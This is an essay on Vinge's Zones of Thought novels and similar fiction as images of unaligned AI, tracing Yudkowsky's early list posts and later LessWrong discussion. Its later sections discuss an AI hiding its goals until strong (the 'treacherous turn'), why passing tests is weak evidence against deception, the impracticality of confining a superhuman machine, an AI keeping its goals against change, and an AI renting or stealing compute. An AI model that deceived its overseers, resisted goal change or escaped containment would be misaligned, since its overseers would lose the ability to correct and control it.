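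Banks also has to find something for the humans to do. No law of physics stops the Minds from doing everything themselves, so people matter largely because the Minds let them. The Culture recruits humans for its interventions in less advanced societies. This works as long as readers believe the Minds are benevolent. Vinge's humans don't need a benevolent superintelligence, because the Blight can't follow them down. When a similarly powerful enemy appears in the Culture's galaxy, other Minds usually have to deal with it.

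Clute (2020) thinks that only Vinge, among the writers who revived space opera in those years, built a galaxy "truly fit for stories to be told within". But he wrote this in an introduction to Vinge's novel, and Banks also set many stories in his galaxy.

### Stross: running away

Stross, a British writer, tried to tell the story straight through in *Accelerando* (2005), nine linked stories about one family before, during and after a Singularity. In the opening story, *Lobsters*, Manfred Macx is contacted in Amsterdam by lobsters whose nervous systems researchers have copied into a computer. They want to get away from humans, whose world they can't understand, and he finds them a place in space.

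A few decades later it is the humans' turn to flee. Superhuman descendants of human software, whom the family call the Vile Offspring, have dismantled the inner planets to make computers. They trade under a system called Economics 2.0, and nobody can take part without giving up most of what makes a mind human. The remaining people live in cities floating in Saturn's atmosphere, where Manfred's daughter Amber campaigns for everyone to leave before the Offspring reach Saturn. Some of the people end up near a brown dwarf, an object too small to become a star.

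Stross keeps his refugees alive without inventing a physical law. His superhuman minds depend on exchanging huge amounts of data, and links get slower and carry less data with distance, so the minds prefer to stay close to their star. Ordinary physics thus gives the humans some of the protection that the zones provide in Vinge's novels. Stross can also have superhuman minds emerge from the reader's own world in the near future, which Vinge can't do in this series because his Earth is stuck in the Slow Zone. But the protection is weaker than Vinge's because it rests on a preference. The Offspring could come after the humans if they wanted to, and the family can't plan a defence against them, only move further away.

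Even Stross doesn't show everything. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* accuses science fiction writers of "leaving the room during the birth of machine sentience". In the middle of *Accelerando*, Amber and her friends travel to another star as copied minds in a ship the size of a drinks can, and by the time they return, the inner planets are disappearing or already gone. The bobbles in *Marooned in Realtime* similarly keep characters away while the world changes. The one superhuman mind that readers get to know, Aineko, spends most of the book as the family's robot cat.

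## The Blight as an image of unaligned AI

Some people who worry about unaligned AI, meaning an AI whose goals conflict with or ignore what humans want, now use the Blight as an example. The comparison is easy to make because the researchers at the High Lab start something they don't understand, and it hides from them until it is too strong to stop. But there is little evidence that the novel gave anyone this worry. In the 1990s, many of its keenest readers online wanted superintelligence to arrive as soon as possible. One of them later did more than anyone to spread alarm about AI, but he had taken other ideas from Vinge.

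### What Yudkowsky took from Vinge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who complained that Vinge's Powers knew too little, later became the best-known advocate of the view that a superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. That makes him the most likely link between the novel and AI safety. He posted frequently to the Extropians mailing list from the age of seventeen, so his early opinions are easy to check.

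Yudkowsky (1998) described his debt to Vinge in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*. He recalled borrowing Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers* from a library and reading on page 47 that history would reach a point "where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". Yudkowsky decided that Vinge was right and that he had found his own life's work. Within months he had published an essay, "Staring Into The Singularity". The Blight does not appear in this account, and the collection came out five years before the novel.

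Yudkowsky knew the novel by the time he published the essay. On 9 November 1996 he told the list that it was fiction and nothing more, and that Vinge could no more write a realistic Power than an amoeba could write a realistic human. But he still used Vinge's word for the minds to come, calling them "the Powers, our future selves", and wrote that "our sole responsibility is to produce something smarter than we are".

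Nine days later, Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay in *Sites* as an attempt to convey "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". The essay included what he called an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

In December Yudkowsky posted three quotations from the essay. All are about the difficulty of writing clever characters, the part of Vinge that had impressed him, and none is about the danger of clever machines. One is Vinge's story of Campbell's rejection letter. In another, the science fiction writer Larry Niven says that an author can spend months on a puzzle that a brilliant character solves in moments, but is in trouble if the character turns out to be wrong. The third is Yudkowsky's own criticism of *Flowers for Algernon*, whose hero is astonished when the laboratory animal that had the same operation breaks down. Yudkowsky thought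 a genius should have expected this, because evolution would already have produced any simple change that raised intelligence without drawbacks.

Yudkowsky's website was reportedly called The Low Beyond, after the novel's geography. The signatures on his messages from 1996 to 1999 give only the addresses of individual pages, so they don't confirm the name. If true, this would only add to the already clear evidence that he liked the book.

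The novel did start one argument that people still have about AI. Another member of the list had suggested that there might be Powers of intermediate size, such as a Jupiter-sized brain. Yudkowsky answered that no Power would stop there, because a smarter being is better at inventing still smarter ones, and "that's why everything goes to infinity." Hanson replied that this depends on how quickly getting smarter becomes harder.

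His point can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose each new mind thinks twice as fast as the one that designed it. If each design takes one and a half times as much work as the last, each step takes three-quarters as long as the previous one, and infinitely many steps would take only four times as long as the first. But if each design takes three times as much work, each step takes one and a half times as long, and progress keeps slowing down. The novel's prologue fits Yudkowsky's view, since the Blight's growth speeds up until it has finished. A novelist can choose this outcome, though, and neither man had any measurements.

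### Arbitrary goals and spare atoms

Yudkowsky and Vinge were soon in direct contact. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) reproduces two posts by Yudkowsky and two by Vinge from Hanson's September debate.

During that debate, Yudkowsky (1998), in *List of Zone Barriers*, gave fourteen reasons why superintelligences might leave humanity more or less alone. He hoped science fiction writers would find the list useful. He admired the audacity of Vinge's Zones of Thought, the seventh entry, but rated the idea "not plausible". For fun, he invented an explanation for it. The Cloud People in the galactic core use up a substance that all thought requires, and the Blight has been stealing some. Countermeasure either persuades the Cloud People to shift their thinking and smother the Blight, or drains the substance from that part of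 the galaxy.

Number fourteen, "weird motivations", is the closest thing on the list to unaligned AI. It is the idea that superintelligences might have essentially arbitrary goals, perhaps even ones that humans had programmed into them. Yudkowsky rated this "very slightly plausible", though he warned that trying it would be incredibly dangerous. He expected it to produce either a childish fantasy of omnipotence or a world of incomprehensible magic. He discussed the Blight in the same message but didn't connect it to superintelligences with arbitrary goals.

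In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, posted the same day, Yudkowsky came closer to his later view. He had once been sure that "the Powers will be ethical" and that he would therefore survive and become one. He was still sure they would be ethical, but he now accepted that ethical Powers might take people apart for their atoms, for simple efficiency. He still thought that going ahead was the only sane course. In March 1999 he was urging people to create an "AI Power" as fast as possible, almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile. He thought delay would greatly increase the chance of a war that killed everybody.

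Yudkowsky later declared everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". By his own account, his mistake was to reason that if moral truth exists, a superintelligence would probably discover it, and that if it doesn't, nothing of value could be lost. The Blight is a fictional counterexample to the first claim, since it is far more intelligent than the people it enslaves but no more moral. But he had already dismissed Vinge's Powers as unrealistic, so the example would probably not have persuaded him.

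### Other readers on the list

The rest of the list used the novel in much the same way. One contributor signed himself Twirlip of Greymist, after the cloud creature on the Known Net. In the same exchange, Damien Sullivan called the zones a gimmick that allows normal humans "to perceive the glory of the Powers", language that doesn't treat the Powers as a warning. Hal Finney's long 1997 analysis of the ending is about distances, languages and the harm caused by the surge. According to a message that Yudkowsky quoted, Finney had learned of the Singularity from *Marooned in Realtime*, where it seems to come from people linking their minds together rather than from AI.

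The Blight became a moral example on the list in 2001, but in connection with terrorism rather than AI. Dai (2001), in *the Blight not evil?*, described an Amazon review posted about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September. The reviewer doubted that the Blight was evil, and complained that Vinge had made Countermeasure good even though it plunged the known universe into a dark age. He also thought Vinge was too kind to Woodcarver, who had experimented on her own people. Wei Dai, a programmer who later wrote a good deal about AI safety, took the review as a sign that some people were competing to be the most tolerant of foreign values.

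Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, answered that a judgement needs a standard, and proposed asking whether each character promoted happiness and self-development in others. He wrote that, by this standard, the Blight uses other beings as "expendable tools" on a far wider scale than Countermeasure does. He added that nobody in the book is entirely good or evil, though Dai wasn't sure he agreed. Neither he nor Dai was discussing AI, but Sandberg's standard would suit an argument about it quite well, because it depends on how a mind treats people and can be applied without knowing the mind's motives.

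These readers clearly did get the idea of the Singularity from Vinge. The wiki of LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, lists three schools of thought about the Singularity and names Vinge as the representative of the "event horizon" school. That school holds that nobody can predict what will happen after smarter-than-human minds arrive.

### The comparison arrives late

People discussed the novel again after Vinge died in March 2024, when language models were on their minds. That year, a reviewer on the Effective Altruism Forum praised the first two Zones novels and drew his lesson about alignment, the problem of getting AI to want what its makers intend, from *A Deepness in the Sky*. He thought the Emergents' trouble with their obsessive Focused workers resembled the trouble people have with language models. He also discussed superintelligence in *A Fire Upon the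 Deep*, but never mentioned the Blight as a character.

In a 2025 LessWrong discussion about the different meanings of AI "doom", one commenter cited the novel's Flenser, the tyrant of Tines' World, rather than the Blight. Flenser links minds into larger and looser groups, much as human bands joined to form societies. The commenter took from this the hopeful idea that a superintelligence built in a similar way might recognise human groups as something like relatives.

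The 2026 LessWrong essay that likened Focus to language models uses the Blight as its example of unaligned AI. The essay describes a superintelligence that seeks power and has no moral regard for lesser life. The Blight spreads through ordinary communication channels, takes over the authorities that people already obey, offers some rewards for submission and gladly sacrifices whole civilisations. The essay blames the people who woke it. They found it in an abandoned archive, thought it looked safe, and believed they could keep it isolated and switch it off if it proved dangerous.

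The author was rereading old favourites and was struck by how much of a world full of language models Vinge had described without having seen one. He claims a resemblance, but doesn't say that the novel shaped his own view of AI or the field.

Another LessWrong commenter wrote that the Blight and *Accelerando*'s Vile Offspring still gave him the creeps decades later, but he thought such books had often had the opposite effect to the one intended. He believed many readers finished them wanting to build the "Torment Nexus", a joke name for an invention that a novelist made up as a warning, and that this kind of fiction had helped create almost messianic believers in the Singularity in the 2000s. Yudkowsky is a partial example, since he had read about the Blight before he urged people in 1996 to hurry toward the Singularity.

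### Where the image fits

The essay is right about carelessness. Much of the worry about unaligned AI is about people like the Straumers, who are curious, ambitious and fairly cautious.

The essay is less accurate about the off switch. Vinge doesn't show the researchers planning to shut anything down, because they think they are using a library. When some of them become suspicious, they try to leave. A modern laboratory has an advantage over the Straumers because it knows it is making an AI and can at least prepare for it to misbehave. The High Lab is a better warning for people who think they are only running a tool.

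The researchers also trust their isolation too much, because the High Lab's remoteness doesn't protect the people inside it. In an essay published a year after the novel, Vinge argued that confining a superhuman machine is impractical.

The Blight's concealment fits the comparison with unaligned AI even better. The newborn Blight lets the humans keep believing they run the network while it gets ready. People who study AI risk worry about a system that behaves well while it is weak because it expects to be stopped otherwise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such a system stops behaving well. Good behaviour is weak evidence that a system is harmless, because a deceptive one would behave the same way while it was weak.

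Suppose there is a ten per cent chance that a system is deceptive. A harmless system always passes a certain test, and a deceptive one passes 95 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 900 harmless ones and 95 deceptive ones would pass, so a system that passes still has about a 9.5 per cent chance of being deceptive. Repeating the test helps very little if the deceptive system knows how to pass it.

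The Blight's spread through networks is also a good match for unaligned AI, though here Vinge was thinking of computer worms, which readers in 1992 already knew about. The Blight is a worm with a superintelligence behind it. Sandor says that its history suggests a scenario from network security in which somebody once destroyed all the known copies of a harmful program, but nobody can be sure that there are no others on a wide network. Finney compared the trade languages that carried the Blight's packets to an advanced version of Java applets, small programs that web pages of the 1990s sent to a visitor's computer.

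The Blight also resembles an unaligned AI in keeping its goals, though neither the essay nor the commenters mention this. On his later website, Yudkowsky argues that a mind able to change itself precisely will tend to keep the goals it started with. An AI that wants to collect stamps will refuse a change that would make it want coins, because it will see that the change leads to fewer stamps. The Blight, unlike ordinary Powers, has kept its goal and still wants its old dominion after five billion years. Sandor fears this constancy more than the Blight's strength, and Yudkowsky's argument gives a reason to expect the same constancy from real machines.

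### An ancient mind and a trained one

The comparison with unaligned AI is weak on the Blight's origin. Its mind was complete before the Earth existed, and the researchers only follow the recipe. Companies train present AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers until a program predicts human writing well, then adjusting them further by rewarding the behaviour they want. If the result has bad goals, the fault is in the training, and the builders can try again, provided they notice.

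The Straumers could not have made the Blight good, because nothing they did affected what it wanted. So the novel can't illustrate the central difficulty of alignment, which is how to give a mind the right goals. The Straumers are like someone who downloads a stranger's program without knowing that it contains a back door.

Another commenter in the *Accelerando* discussion contrasted Stross's book with Vinge's. In Stross's, an enormous supply of computing power carries a whole society beyond human understanding, while in Vinge's, whoever runs a particular algorithm gets a superintelligence. AI has so far depended heavily on the amount of computing power, so it is more like *Accelerando* in this respect. A secret algorithm that a small team could run at a remote outpost would be much harder to guard against than a project needing huge data centres, because nobody would notice it in advance.

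People who train a large model don't write the methods it uses, and they understand only part of what happens inside it. In this respect, the Straumers are in the same position with the machines they build from somebody else's instructions.

### Cruelty, indifference and ordinary Powers

The commenter who still found the Blight creepy thought it was a poor guide to our universe. In his reading, the humans have the bad luck to dig up a superintelligence with "an unusually perverse value function", which enjoys tormenting lesser minds and will sacrifice a lot of efficiency to do it. He called this much worse than an existential risk such as human extinction. He wasn't sure what the moral was, but suggested that people should either be thankful if the worst thing a superintelligence wants is their atoms or realise that they never had any control over it.

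He overstates the Blight's cruelty, since the only serious evidence for it is Greenstalk's suffering. The Blight lets the cargo ship go because it thinks the children don't matter, which would be odd for a mind that hurt people for pleasure. The 2026 essay is closer to the text on this point, because it describes the Blight as having little regard for other life and sacrificing it for power.

But the commenter is right that the Blight is unusual, which weakens the comparison more than its possible cruelty does. Most Powers in the novel leave the people below them alone, and the commenter points out that Vinge designed the setting so that Powers gain nothing by spreading across the galaxy.

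People who fear unaligned AI usually argue that a superintelligence doesn't need strange or malicious values to be a threat, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and fewer people in the way. If they are right, most Powers would be dangerous, and the Blight would be unusual only because it came back. A reader who learned about superintelligence from the novel alone might instead conclude that it is sensible to create many superintelligences as long as people avoid suspicious archives.

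Yudkowsky's 1998 remark about spare atoms expresses the usual worry about unaligned AI better than anything in the novel does, because the remark involves no villain. He even thought that the Powers who took people apart would be ethical.

### Somewhere to run

The zones limit the Blight in a way that nothing limits an AI on Earth. Yudkowsky noted in 1998 that among Vinge's books only *A Fire Upon the Deep* has "Powers of pure AI", and that dealing with such a Power in fiction "requires a great big Zone". Vinge's earlier books had mostly featured people who improve their own minds, a slower process that leaves room for a plot. Yudkowsky expected real superintelligence to come from AI.

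Earth has something faintly like the zones. A large AI model can't run on a cheap phone, and most computers would be too weak for one that copied itself around the internet. Its agents might have to be less capable than it is, as the Blight's are. But an AI could rent or steal better computers, while no amount of money would let the Blight think in the Slow Zone. Hardware also improves every year, so a machine that can't run such a mind now might be replaced by one that can.

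The zones also give the humans a place where they are the equals of anyone. Jefri and Johanna are safer at the Bottom than they would be in the High Beyond, and the whole plot moves towards that safety. People on Earth who lost control of a superintelligence would have nowhere to go that it couldn't reach.

### Did anyone save the galaxy out of kindness?

The 2026 essay ends its discussion of the Blight by noting that, in the novel, superintelligences in the Transcend who care about the people of the Beyond help to stop it. The essay warns that people who create a Blight in our world have little reason to expect such luck.

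Old One is the only such Power the reader gets to know, and it is a poor example of caring. Through Pham, it refuses to help until the Blight is killing it. It then leaves the godshatter in Pham and calls the ship that saves Ravna and her friends. These acts could be kindness, but revenge or a wish to have its last plan succeed would explain them equally well, and Vinge never says which it was.

Countermeasure isn't conscious, so it can't care about anybody, though its makers might have. If Sandor is right that they spread copies across the network, they went to a lot of trouble to protect people who hadn't been born yet. But Countermeasure saves the galaxy by wrecking thousands of civilisations, and the people who die when their machines fail might not have thought its makers kind. The essay attributes trillions of deaths to the Blight, but the surge that stopped it may have caused a large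 part of them.

The characters who clearly act out of care, such as the Olsndots, Ravna and Blueshell, have little power, and all of them would have failed without help from a superintelligence.

The essay's warning is sound, but the reason it gives is doubtful. The galaxy survives because somebody had beaten the Blight before and left the means to do it again. The first superintelligence on Earth would have no predecessor, so nobody could have stored a defence against it. The novel doesn't suggest that several superintelligences would keep one another in check either, since the Blight murders at least three Powers while the others apparently do nothing.
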